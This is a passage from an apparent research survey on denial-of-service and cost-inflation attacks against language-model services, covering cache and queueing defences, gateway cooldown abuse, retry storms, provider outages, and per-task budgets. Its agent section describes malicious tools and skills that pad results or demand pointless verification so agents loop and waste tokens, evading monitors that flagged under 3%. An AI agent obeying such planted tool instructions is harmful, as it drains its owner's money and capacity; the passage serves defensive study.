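The benefit depended heavily on the size of the cache. With 511 usable blocks and a constant stream of new prefixes from the attacker, the victim's hit rate rose from 5.5% under the usual rule, which deletes the least recently used blocks, to 14.9% with PrefixShield. The 95th percentile of time to first token stayed at about 1.4 seconds. With 4,096 blocks, the hit rate rose from 4.9% to 84.9%. When the attacker added new prefixes slowly, the hit rate was 98.9% with PrefixShield, but it was 98.6% with an existing deletion rule that does not distinguish between customers.

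Ordinary users lost little or nothing in the tests, and an active group could still use almost the whole cache when the other was idle. On a busy server, customers who submit many long documents for the first time are likely to be worse off. They go into debt just as an attacker does, so the server deletes their prefixes first and has to repeat the prefill when they ask follow-up questions.

PrefixShield protects only saved prefixes. It does not limit the memory that running requests occupy, so it would not stop Fill and Squeeze. The prototype also took 3.1 milliseconds to choose what to delete from 4,096 blocks. If that time grows in proportion to the number of blocks, it would be about 70 milliseconds for a cache of 1.5 million tokens, longer than many decoding steps. Wang and Buyya propose an index to avoid searching every block.

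### PD3F: queueing by reputation

In *PD3F*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to identify hostile customers by the resources their requests use. For each request, their system records the running time, peak GPU memory, peak GPU utilisation and the lengths of the prompt and answer. It then compares both the total load and the overall pattern of these figures with those of past benign requests.

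Each customer has a queue and a reputation score. A request that is normal on both comparisons raises the score, and one that is abnormal on both lowers it sharply. In each round, the server answers prompts from the customers with the highest scores. Customers who have waited a long time regain some of their score, so the system does not shut them out permanently.

The score also affects the length of answers. If a customer's score is $S$ and the initial score was $S_0$, the system starts trying to end an answer after

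$$L_{\min} + \frac{S}{S_0}\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

tokens, where $L_{\max}$ is the server's limit and $L_{\min}$ is normally twice the average benign answer. It does so by making the end-of-sequence token more likely. With an average of 400 tokens and a limit of 16,384, a customer whose score has fallen by half reaches this point after about 8,600 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested six open models against three attacks. In most cases, the server completed more than four times as many benign requests per second as it did with first-come, first-served scheduling, and more than twice as many as when customers simply took turns. Precision and recall in detecting attacks averaged at least 98%.

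Without an attack, four models finished the same work 9% to 20% faster than with first-come, first-served scheduling, and one took 5% longer. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer, 7,916 seconds instead of 4,750. Zhang and colleagues describe the methods as comparable in normal use, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama result.

The benign prompts were school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. Most of these need only short answers, so they barely test how the system treats a customer who regularly asks for long reports. That customer could lose reputation, wait longer and receive answers that end early. The system also answers prompts in rounds, which resembles static batching, so the gains may be smaller on a server where continuous batching already lets short requests pass long ones.

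### One attacker with many accounts

All of these defences depend on identifying which requests come from the same party. If VTC shares a server among 10 honest customers and 90 accounts controlled by one attacker, and all of them always have prompts waiting, each account receives about 1% of the service. The honest customers together get only a tenth of the server, even though VTC's counters show equal service for every account.

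Extra accounts weaken the other methods too. With a memory quota of 5% per account, 20 accounts can fill the cache. In PrefixShield's tests, a group that created blocks at about half its refill rate built up no debt, and the victim gained no protection. An attacker could therefore spread the same load over several groups that each stay within their rate. PD3F gives a new account the standard initial score, and the first hostile prompt causes harm before the score can fall.

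Wang and colleagues therefore specify a memory quota for each entity, such as a company, rather than for each account. A provider can do this for business customers whose identity and payment details it has checked. It is much harder on a free tier, where an email address may be all that distinguishes one customer from another.

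## Do spare GPUs, autoscaling and failover protect a model service?

A provider can keep GPUs in reserve, start more when load rises (autoscaling), or redirect requests when part of the service breaks (failover). Spare capacity helps every user no matter who sent the load, so an attacker can't get around it by opening more accounts, as they can with a quota.

### Spare GPUs

Wang and colleagues tested whether more hardware stops Fill and Squeeze, an attack that fills the KV cache and then holds it at its limit. They ran the attack at a fixed strength against a model on two, four and eight GPUs. Eight GPUs neutralised it. With four, other users waited much less for their first token than with two, because the attacker could no longer fill enough memory to force repeated evictions.

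The GPUs worked as one machine through tensor parallelism. Each GPU stored part of the model and did part of every calculation, so the group needed only one copy of the parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes. If the server can use 90% of each 48-gigabyte GPU, as in these experiments, two GPUs have roughly 70 gigabytes left for the cache and eight have roughly 330. An attack just large enough to fill the smaller cache would take up about a fifth of the larger one.

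Large services also run many separate copies of a model, each with its own cache. Eight single-GPU copies would have about 27 gigabytes of cache each, and an attacker who could direct all the load to one copy would have to fill only that copy's cache. An attacker may be able to do this where the load balancer sends prompts with the same opening text to the copy that already has that text cached. A botnet flood is harder to direct at one site of an anycast network.

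Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who sends more requests as server capacity grows. At the prices used earlier, an attacker pays about $15 an hour to fill an eight-GPU server's cache with long answers, and the provider pays $20 an hour to rent the server. Doubling the number of servers doubles both amounts. But keeping a spare server costs the provider about $14,600 a month, while the attacker pays only during the attack.

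Idle network capacity costs much less than idle GPUs. If bandwidth cost 10 cents a month per megabit per second (an assumed price), Cloudflare's entire 500 Tbps would cost $50 million a month. Anthropic rents a single data centre, Colossus 1, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Leaving a tenth of it idle would waste $125 million a month. A provider can recover part of that by using the spare GPUs for work that can wait, such as batch jobs, and stopping that work in an emergency.

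GPUs are also harder to reassign than bandwidth, because a GPU can serve only the model it has loaded, whereas a router can drop packets for any customer. On 10 February 2026, one group of servers for GPT-5.2 ran short of capacity, and paying ChatGPT customers saw errors for about 105 minutes. OpenAI (2026) explains that the group had not fully recovered from an earlier reallocation. Engineers moved in capacity from other service tiers, but some of it was incompatible, caused more errors and had to be removed. Constantin describes a similar problem on a larger scale at SpaceX, which struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

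Even compatible spare GPUs help only if requests are routed to them. On 14 July 2026, a configuration change sent far more web traffic than intended to a small part of ChatGPT's capacity, and some users could not load the site for about 40 minutes. OpenAI (2026) describes the cause as an internal error, not an attack.

Load can also become uneven inside a single model. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Providers spread the experts over several GPUs, and each layer has to wait for the busiest one. If that GPU receives a share $w$ of the experts' work, the group can do this work at most

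$$\frac{1}{w}$$

times as fast as one GPU. With an even spread over eight GPUs, that is eight times. If hostile prompts sent half the work to one GPU, it would be only twice, however many other GPUs the provider added. Highly repetitive text might do this, because the model tends to send similar tokens to the same experts. The provider can place copies of a busy expert on several GPUs, but it has to notice the imbalance first and have memory to spare for the copies.

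### Autoscaling

An autoscaler starts extra servers when load passes a threshold and removes them after load has stayed low for a while. The operator pays less for idle GPUs, but the extra capacity arrives late because the autoscaler has to detect the rise, find free GPUs, start the machine and load the model. Copying the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 112 seconds over a 10-gigabit link and 11 seconds over a 100-gigabit one, not counting the other steps. An attack as short as the record 35-second flood could end before a new server answered its first prompt.

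A new server also starts with an empty prefix cache. Unless it can fetch saved prefixes from elsewhere, it has to repeat the full prefill for every conversation that moves to it, so at first it adds less capacity than its hardware would otherwise allow.

An attacker can exploit the delay by alternating bursts and pauses, which keeps the system scaling up and down. Security researchers call this a Yo-Yo attack. Let $T_s$ be the time from the start of a burst until the extra servers are ready, and $T_h$ the time the autoscaler keeps them after load falls. The attacker sends traffic for $T_s$, stops just as help arrives, waits until the autoscaler removes the servers, and starts again. Hostile traffic flows for only a fraction

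$$\frac{T_s}{T_s+T_h}$$

of the time. Suppose the autoscaler reacts after one minute, a server takes five more minutes to start, and the autoscaler removes it after 15 idle minutes. The attacker then sends traffic 29% of the time. Users have a slow service for 6 of every 21 minutes, and the operator pays for the extra servers for 20 of them. If each burst triggers ten extra eight-GPU servers, they cost about $190 an hour and do almost no useful work.

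The attack disrupts users more when servers take longer to start. If detecting a burst and starting the servers took 30 seconds in total, each burst would slow the service for only that long. The operator could also keep the extra servers for an hour after each burst. Users would then have a slow service for 6 of every 66 minutes, but the operator would pay for the extra servers almost continuously, as with permanent spare capacity.

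Autoscaling can prevent an outage during a steady attack, but the company has to pay for the extra servers. A company that normally rents two eight-GPU servers and scales up to 20 pays an extra $360 an hour, or $8,640 a day. A cap on the number of servers limits the cost, but users have to wait again once the service reaches it.

Automatic capacity control can also fail without an attacker. On 4 March 2026, an internal scheduling system made a large batch of queued infrastructure changes at once, temporarily reducing the capacity available to several models. API customers saw errors and delays for about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026).

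### Shared failure records

Many organisations use their own gateway to reach several model deployments, which are endpoints run by outside providers or in-house. When a deployment returns errors, the gateway stops using it for a short "cooldown" and sends requests to another one. Users avoid waiting for a deployment that is likely to fail, and the failing deployment has time to recover.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooldown Landmines*, showed that one customer can use this mechanism to keep others away from healthy deployments. They studied LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives each customer a separate quota but keeps one cooldown record per deployment, which all customers share. If other deployments are available, a single HTTP 429 error ("too many requests") can start a cooldown, which lasts five seconds by default.

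The attacker in Gao and colleagues' study is an ordinary customer with a valid key and harmless prompts. In the first attack, the attacker has used up their allowance, so the gateway refuses their next request. But the request names a deployment, and the gateway records the refusal as a failure of that deployment. Two refused requests, one for each of the victim's two main deployments, were enough to move the victim to a fallback, although neither request reached a model server. The attacker has to know the deployments' identifiers, and Gao and colleagues did not measure how hard those are to find.

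The gateway did very little work to refuse these requests. The harm came from what it recorded afterwards, which the inequality in the first section does not include.

The second attack uses requests that the gateway accepts. In one test, each customer could send 15 requests a minute, but the two main deployments together accepted only 12. The attacker sent 14 requests and overloaded both. The gateway then moved the victim's requests from a deployment labelled "US" to one labelled "EU".

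A cooldown can outlast the overload that caused it. If the deployment's limit clears at time $\tau_{\text{clear}}$ and the record expires at $\tau_{\text{expire}}$, the gateway leaves a working deployment unused for

$$\tau_{\text{expire}} - \tau_{\text{clear}}.$$

Gao and colleagues checked this on a real vLLM server with a 15-second cooldown. Three, six and nine seconds after the attack stopped, requests sent directly to the server succeeded, but the gateway still rejected the victim's requests.

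Adding replicas makes the attack harder, but the burst it needs grows only in proportion to their number. Each simulated replica accepted eight requests every two seconds. With two replicas, bursts of up to 16 requests never moved the victim in ten trials, while bursts of 20 or more always did. Gao and colleagues then tested groups of two to eight replicas. Bursts four requests below the group's total capacity never put the whole group into cooldown, and bursts 12 above it always did, so the threshold for eight replicas lies between 60 and 76 requests. An attacker can use short requests, because the deployments' limits count requests and not the work they cause.

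The attacker can repeat the burst before users have much time to recover. In one 90-second run with a burst every 25 seconds, the gateway denied 148 of the victim's 219 requests, although the attacker was active only about 1.5% of the time. No quota restricted the attacker's key, and the simulated servers answered almost instantly, so an attacker would probably have to be active for longer on a real service.

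Some customers are allowed to process data only in a particular region, and switching to a fallback can break that restriction. When the attack had excluded every deployment in the permitted region, the gateway sent the victim's request to a forbidden region in all 20 trials. With fallback disabled, it denied the request in all 20.

Organisations also guard against wrong answers by having several model calls vote. Gao and colleagues built a workflow with five voters, one of them controlled by an attacker who always voted for answer A. Without the attack, the group chose another answer on eight of nine questions. When the attack blocked the other four voters, all eight decisions changed to A. Requiring at least three valid votes prevented this, but then the group reached no decision on any of the nine questions.

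### Separate records and what they cost

Gao and colleagues tested two repairs. For the first attack, the gateway marks refusals caused by a customer's own quota and no longer counts them as deployment failures. For the second, the gateway keeps a separate cooldown record of 429 errors for each tenant, but still shares records of other errors, such as a crashed server. The table compares the second repair with the original software, using requests the victim sent after the deployments had recovered.

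| | Shared records | Separate records |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's requests sent to the fallback | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Victim's requests served just after an overload, 64 tenants | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Requests reaching the overloaded deployments, 64 tenants (median) | 15 | 209 |
| Victim's requests served just after a server fault, 4 tenants | 35 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Median response time in normal use, 16 tenants | 19 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds |

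With separate records, each tenant must discover an overload for itself, which sends far more requests to deployments that cannot serve them. An attacker with many accounts could make this worse, because each account starts without a cooldown. The researchers could not explain the poorer result after server faults.

Cutting the cooldown from 12 seconds to one also restored the victim's access in all five trials. But it released the attacker just as quickly, and twice as many requests reached the overloaded deployments.

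Most of these tests used simulated model servers, and none targeted a working service. Kong, another gateway, had a similar weakness when set to detect failed servers only from the errors customers received. This setting is off by default. Regular test requests from the gateway restored access after about nine seconds.

Separate records for 429 errors make sense if the error concerns only one customer's quota, but a 429 error can have other causes. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 its systems wrongly refused requests to its coding tool Codex with 429 errors during a wider disruption. In such a case a shared record would be more useful, because everyone has the same problem.

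### Retries that keep a service down

Cooldowns also prevent retries from overwhelming a recovering service. In a metastable failure, the system's reaction to a fault prevents recovery even after the fault is gone.

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Each client waits ten seconds for a reply and then retries, up to two times. A brief fault leaves a backlog of 12,000 requests, so new ones wait at least 12 seconds. Their clients retry, but the server still works through the abandoned requests in order of arrival. Retries soon raise the load to 2,100 requests a second, although customers are asking for no more than before. The backlog keeps growing, and every reply arrives too late.

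If $L$ is the normal load, $R$ the number of retries and $C$ the capacity, the failure can sustain itself when

$$L\,(1+R) > C.$$

To rule it out with spare capacity alone, the operator in this example would have to keep normal load below 333 requests a second, a third of what the servers can handle. Limiting retries and dropping requests whose clients have already given up both cost much less. Dropping those requests is especially important for a model server, where an abandoned prompt may otherwise hold GPU memory for minutes.

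Retries made an outage worse at OpenAI on 3 February 2026. A faulty configuration change, not an attack, disrupted logins and conversations, and clients retried. The extra traffic slowed the system that distributes configurations, which delayed the repair. Most regions recovered within 51 minutes, but one took almost three hours. OpenAI (2026) planned to add circuit breakers, which stop requests to a failing service much as cooldowns do. During the capacity shortage a week later, its engineers disabled some retries and deliberately refused part of the load.

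An attacker could exploit the same feedback by causing only the initial overload, which legitimate clients would then prolong by retrying. Retries from legitimate resolvers did this during the attack on Dyn. CoAP's retransmission rules make such feedback less likely in IoT networks. Clients of a model service may follow similar rules, but that is up to their developers.

Automatic DDoS protection can also interrupt recovery from an outage. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers cut off traffic to and from a region. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic DDoS protection started dropping traffic in more regions, causing a second wave of errors. OpenAI (2026) does not explain what triggered the protection. Traffic that suddenly returns or moves to another region can look like a flood, so any service that combines failover with automatic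 filtering risks having its recovery interrupted in this way.

### Several providers at once

A customer can protect itself against the failure of one AI company by using a second, as the operators of the DNS root do. On 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI companies had problems at the same time. Anthropic recorded errors on several Claude models from about 13:23 UTC, and SpaceXAI's Grok began to fail at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Some users could not reach ChatGPT or Codex from about 14:43 to 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic's outage ended by 16:16, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

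OpenAI blamed its outage on a routing error, and Anthropic blamed an unspecified "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to affected "compute partners", as Bell (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, so one failure could have caused both companies' outages, but Anthropic did not name an outside provider. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm them. Nobody has established a common cause, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI did not attribute their outages to an attack.

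The outages could have been a coincidence. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives uptimes over 90 days of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime. If the two failed independently, both would be down for an average of

$$0.0036 \times 0.006 \times 90\ \text{days} \approx 2.8\ \text{minutes}$$

in each 90-day period. On 3 September they were down together for about 34 minutes. But such minutes do not come evenly spread. If ChatGPT's downtime consisted of half-hour incidents and Claude's of two-hour ones, random timing would make two of them overlap about once every two years. An overlap of all three services would be rarer still.

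As Ticong (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, customers who used one of these companies as a backup for another had little protection that morning, whatever the cause. Switching providers can even spread a failure. If three equally large providers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, its customers would push the other two to 105% each. There is no evidence that this happened on 3 September.

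A customer's second provider may also refuse the extra traffic. OpenAI's rule of thumb for large customers is to spread a tenfold increase in traffic over about an hour and a half, which is longer than many outages last. Customers can reduce this problem by always sending each provider a substantial share of their ordinary traffic, but they then have to make sure their prompts work on more than one model.

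## What changes when the victim's own AI agent sends the requests?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker sends the prompts. An AI agent is a program that sends prompts on its owner's behalf, calling a language model in a loop. The model chooses a tool, such as a web search or a database query. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt, which the model uses to decide what to do next. The owner pays for every call, so an attacker who controls what one tool returns can spend the owner's money without having an account.

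Agents can overspend even when nobody attacks them. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents exceeded their budgets. An agent that retries a failing step at a few cents a time can spend thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The catalogue includes only known failures, so it does not show how common such failures are.

### Paying for the same result many times

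A language model does not remember earlier calls. The host, the software that runs the agent, therefore includes the history in each new call, and the provider charges for reading it again. Suppose the first prompt has $P$ tokens and each tool result adds $T$. The first call reads $P$ tokens, the second $P+T$, and the $n$th $P+(n-1)T$. Over $N$ calls, the total is

$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T.$$

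With $P = 2{,}000$, $T = 3{,}000$ and $N = 20$, the owner pays for 610,000 input tokens, although the tool returned only 57,000. Doubling the calls to 40 roughly quadruples the total, to 2.42 million.

The agent's input grows in the same way during legitimate tasks. An attacker makes it grow faster by padding the tool's results and giving the agent a reason to call the tool again, such as a note that more matches are on the next page.

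Caching lowers the bill, but part of it still grows with the square of $N$. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed, each result costs the full price once and a tenth of that in every later call. The 20 calls then cost as much as 114,100 full-price tokens, less than a fifth of the original total.

### What the attacks cost

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs. Its attacker controls the results of a service that the owner has already connected to the agent, but cannot access the host, the owner's account or the user's request.

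The first test of the mechanism used eight short sessions in which an agent searched three pages for a document. When the first result contained 400 tokens of padding, the agent read about 400 extra tokens on each of the next three calls. When every result contained padding, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214, matching the formula. The excess disappeared when the host removed the padding. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so the user would have had no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

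The main experiment had 243 sessions, with and without attacks, on six model families. In the worst session, the agent's total input was 14,293 times the input of its first call. This figure depends heavily on the length of the first prompt, because the ratio is

$$N + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{T}{P}.$$

The 20-call example has a ratio of 305. With a first prompt of 50 tokens instead of 2,000, the ratio would be 11,420, even though the total token count would be slightly lower. Ordinary sessions also have ratios well above 1. On Mistral Large, which produced the record, the median ratio was 24 without an attack and 4,337 with constant padding.

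Costs in dollars are easier to interpret. The table covers the 78 sessions for which Zhang and colleagues had list prices, and it ignores cache discounts:

| What the tool returned | Sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 9 | $0.01 | $0.03 |
| Constant padding | 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 |
| Padding in changing formats | 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 |
| Requests to call other tools on the same server | 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 |
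| Small results at first, larger ones later | 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 |
| Requests for long answers | 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 |
| Results that grew on a fixed schedule | 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 |

The ordinary sessions used a different task, so the comparison is only approximate.

The total input from an attack depended largely on how long the agent kept running. On Llama 3.3, the agent stopped within two turns in all nine sessions with constant padding, and total input averaged 23 times that of the first call. When results started small and grew later, the agent ran for longer and the average rose to 386 times.

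### Keeping, deleting or compressing the history

The host does not have to send every old result back to the model. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 tasks with two providers under three rules: keep all earlier results in full, delete them, or replace them with short summaries of the facts. A fixed program wrote the summaries, so they needed no extra model calls.

On tasks with large results, keeping them all cost 21% to 36% more on average than deleting or summarising them. Each task had only three tool steps, and the formula suggests the difference would be larger in longer tasks.

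With deletion, the agent completed only 2 of the 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, whichever provider it used. With summaries, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. Summaries therefore look like the best of the three options, but the program that writes them has to pick out the facts that matter, which is easier for the sums, rankings and votes in this test than for open-ended research.

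### Four limits on the host

Even a compressed history can lead to many more calls, so Zhang and colleagues also built four limits into the host. The host checks them before it sends anything back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions, and the moderate one works as follows:

| What the host limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
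| Growth from one call to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the growth exceeds 2,000 tokens |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
| Spending | $0.10 per session |

All three versions stopped all 41 recorded attacks, usually because the prompt had grown too fast. Of 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23, and a provider's own limit on message size stopped the other two. The growth limit raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs.

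Long legitimate tasks were a bigger problem. The moderate limit on tool use interrupted all 60 test workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. It would also stop the 20-call example at about the sixth call, after at most 57,000 input tokens, but it would stop a legitimate task of that length too. Zhang and colleagues then made the limit on consecutive turns depend on how fast the history was growing. The revised limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, though the spending limit still stopped seven.

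Zhang and colleagues also tested the spending limit alone on 24 tasks. With a fixed limit of $0.10, the agent completed 13 tasks, and the limit stopped nine others after nine of their ten steps. With a second version that released up to $0.16 as the host confirmed progress, the agent completed 22. The larger budget alone could explain the improvement, as the researchers acknowledge.

Few published tools include limits of this kind. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 17 had a safeguard from any of the four categories, only one set a limit on cost, and none covered all four.

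This does not show how many agents are unprotected, because the repositories contain tool servers and connection software, while the limits belong on the host. An operator can also set limits outside the code. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit closed Zhang and colleagues' report of the problem because they considered such limits the host application's job.

### Tools and skills that waste resources

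A malicious tool can also increase an agent's output. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tool servers so that the agent had to call a tool several times and write long, useless text in each call before it received the correct result. A cap of $M$ tokens per answer does not prevent this, because the agent can still produce up to $nM$ tokens over $n$ calls.

Across six models and two sets of tasks, the agents wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per request. The largest increase was 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. In 76% to 96% of cases, the attack worked and the agent still completed the user's task, so checking the final answer would not have revealed it. Safety monitors that examined the agents' behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

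Zhou and colleagues ran the models on their own eight-GPU server. The attacks raised peak KV cache use from below 1% in most cases to between 35% and 74%, and slowed an ordinary workload on the same server to about half its normal speed. When an organisation hosts its own model, an attack meant to run up costs can therefore also slow the service for everyone.

The multipliers were much smaller in a complete agent with commercial models. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users can extend with "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts). A malicious skill made the agent go through a long and pointless verification process, which increased input between 2.7-fold and 16.4-fold on three models.

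The agents often wrote short scripts to generate the text that the skill required, so they produced little output themselves. Most of the added tokens came from rereading the history. OpenClaw also used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens for an ordinary request, and this high baseline makes any multiplier smaller.

A small multiplier can still add a lot to the bill if the original request is expensive. The strongest version of the attack raised the cost of a request on Gemini 2.5 Pro 15-fold, from 2 cents to 29. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 it raised the cost only 5.4-fold, but from 19 cents to $1.01, and the agent failed to return the expected answer. These are upper estimates because they leave out cache discounts.

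Agents can also run out of memory or disk space. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes AgentDoS, a program that searches agents for such weaknesses. It found 36 weaknesses across 16 of 20 open-source agents. The attacker in this study is a user who sends requests to the agent, not someone who controls a tool.

One agent would download any file a user asked for. It stopped each download after 30 seconds, or about 300 megabytes, and limited the number of turns per session. But it never deleted the files, and an attacker could keep starting new sessions. About 34 downloads would fill a 10-gigabyte disk, the default size in the tests. An attacker could also leave the disk almost full, so that an innocent user's next request caused the failure and made that user appear responsible.

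The developers of AutoGPT, one of the affected agents, fixed a similar flaw by limiting each file to 100 megabytes and each task's folder to 1 gigabyte, and by deleting the folder when the task ends. Luo and colleagues note that such limits can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work, such as a literature review that needs many papers.

### Why account limits can complete the attack

A provider's account limit cannot separate this traffic from normal use, because the owner's agent sends every request with a valid key. The attacker needs no identity of their own. Replacing the key would help if someone had stolen it, but here the owner would give the new key to the same agent, which would keep using the same tool.

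The spending limit can also turn a high bill into an outage. Zhang and colleagues measured costs of up to $3.40 per session, and at that rate 147 sessions would use up a monthly limit of $500. The provider would then pause the account, which would stop every other agent that uses it. A lower limit would cause the outage sooner, while a higher one would let the attacker spend more of the victim's money.

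Per-minute limits may take effect too late or not at all. Anthropic's input limit, for example, does not count text read from the cache. In the most expensive *Clawdrain* test on Claude, about 95% of the input was cached, so most of it might not have counted towards such a limit.

IoT operators have the same difficulty with a compromised device inside their network. If a hijacked camera in a factory floods the local MQTT broker, its messages never cross the factory's internet connection, so a rate limit there can't stop them. The operator needs a limit for each device at the broker, or a switch that can isolate the camera. For an agent, the provider's gateway corresponds to the factory's internet connection, and the operator can inspect and limit each tool separately on the host.

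A list of approved tools is not enough, because it limits which tools the agent can call, but an approved tool can still return as much text as the host will accept. The manufacturer's network rules for a light bulb similarly restrict which connections the bulb can make but not how much traffic it sends.

Defence is harder for the host than for the broker, though. A broker can discard a camera's messages without affecting the thermometers, but a host that discards a tool's result may cause the task that needed it to fail. A tool also has to send its padding only once, because the host repeats it in every later call, whereas the camera has to send every hostile message itself.

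### Budgets per task

A per-task budget prevents any one task from using up the whole account. Because total input grows with the square of the number of calls, even a generous budget stops a padded task fairly soon. In the earlier example, a budget of 100,000 input tokens allows eight calls, and doubling it allows only three more. If each result had 500 tokens instead of 3,000, the smaller budget would allow 16 calls.

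The budget limits the damage but does not stop the attack. Zhou and colleagues found that even under tight limits, their attack succeeded on most models and used as much of the budget as it could. A compromised tool could therefore waste the full budget of every task that calls it, unless the host also stops using tools that repeatedly exhaust budgets.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into subtasks with separate token budgets. The host sets the subtasks before the agent starts. It estimates each budget from ordinary runs of similar tasks, using a value near the top of the range. It grants each budget only once, so the agent cannot get a new one by retrying or restarting the subtask.

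For each model call, the host reserves the most budget the call could use and then releases what the agent does not use, as some providers do. The agent can start the next subtask only after the host confirms that the current one is complete, for example by checking an order database. The next subtask starts with a short summary instead of the full history. The host also keeps a tenth of the total budget for recovery and allows at most three recovery attempts per task.

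Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 tasks, most of them in customer service for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks. Without an attack, the defence made almost no difference to the Qwen model they used. It completed 76% of tasks with or without the defence, using about 180,000 tokens per task. The table shows the strongest version of each attack on the same model:

| Attack | Tokens per task without the defence | Tokens per task with the defence | Change in task success |
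|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four padded messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The defence saved the most tokens when a single result was enormous. It saved few against false errors, which had not added many. Against the padded messages, it cut token use by 23%, but the agent completed only 43% of tasks, compared with 57% without the defence. An attacker may therefore still prevent much of the work from getting done, even when the defence prevents a large bill.

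The recovery reserve raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 21–31% to 55–64% across all strengths of the three attacks. However, the attacks used fixed padding and fixed errors, so the tests do not show how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to the budgets.

The design also depends on a trusted host. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot change the host, its budget records or the databases it checks, and cannot call the model without going through the host. This is reasonable for a company that runs the host on its own servers, separately from the agent, but less realistic for a personal agent that runs downloaded skills on the same machine as the host. A malicious script on that machine might alter the budget records or use the owner's key to call the model directly.

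The host also needs a reliable way to tell when a subtask is complete. It can check a database to see whether a customer has received a refund, but it has no similar way to check whether a literature review covers everything it should. For open-ended work like this, the operator has to rely on a simpler cap on the whole task, which may stop the agent just before it finishes.

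## Can attackers be made to pay for the load they cause?

Budgets and quotas cap the load that one sender can cause. A defender can also require senders to do computation, use bandwidth or pay money for each request, or to prove their identity first. Each requirement works only if it is harder for attackers to meet than for honest users.

### Client puzzles

*Client Puzzles* (Juels and Brainard, 1999) compares a SYN flood to a saboteur who disables a restaurant by booking all its tables. It proposes that a server under attack reply to each request with a small computational puzzle and set aside memory only after the client returns the solution.

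The puzzle relies on a hash function, a calculation that is quick to perform but practically impossible to reverse. The server hashes a secret together with details of the request to get a number $x$, then hashes $x$ to get $y$. It sends the client $y$ and all of $x$ except $k$ bits. The client tries values for the missing bits until the hash matches $y$, which takes on average about

$$2^{k-1}$$

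attempts. The server can recompute $x$ to check the solution, so it stores nothing in the meantime, as with SYN cookies. At an illustrative 5 million hashes a second, a laptop solves a 20-bit puzzle in about a tenth of a second and a 24-bit puzzle in 1.7 seconds. Stebila (2011) suggests a few seconds of processor time as a typical difficulty.

If a client must solve a puzzle that takes $d$ seconds before each request, each processor can make at most $1/d$ requests a second, however many addresses or accounts its owner has. *Client Puzzles* (Nygren, 2016), an expired internet draft, proposed puzzles for encrypted connections because rate limiting becomes much harder when many bots attack. A one-second puzzle would cut a bot from perhaps 1,000 handshakes a second to one. It would not slow the *ThinkTrap* attack, which needs only one prompt every six seconds.

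A botnet also brings its own processors. If $B$ hijacked machines attack a service with room for $H$ extra requests a second, the puzzle has to take at least

$$d = \frac{B}{H}$$

seconds. With 100,000 machines and room for 1,000 requests, that is 100 seconds. An honest user with a laptop would wait just as long, and one with a phone five times slower would wait more than eight minutes.

### The objection from e-mail

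Researchers proposed a similar scheme against spam in 1992, in which senders would have to complete a computation for each e-mail. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the computation would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to hold back spammers who steal processing time from other people's computers. The two answers were similar. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that this level of difficulty would prevent many legitimate senders from sending as much e-mail as they did.

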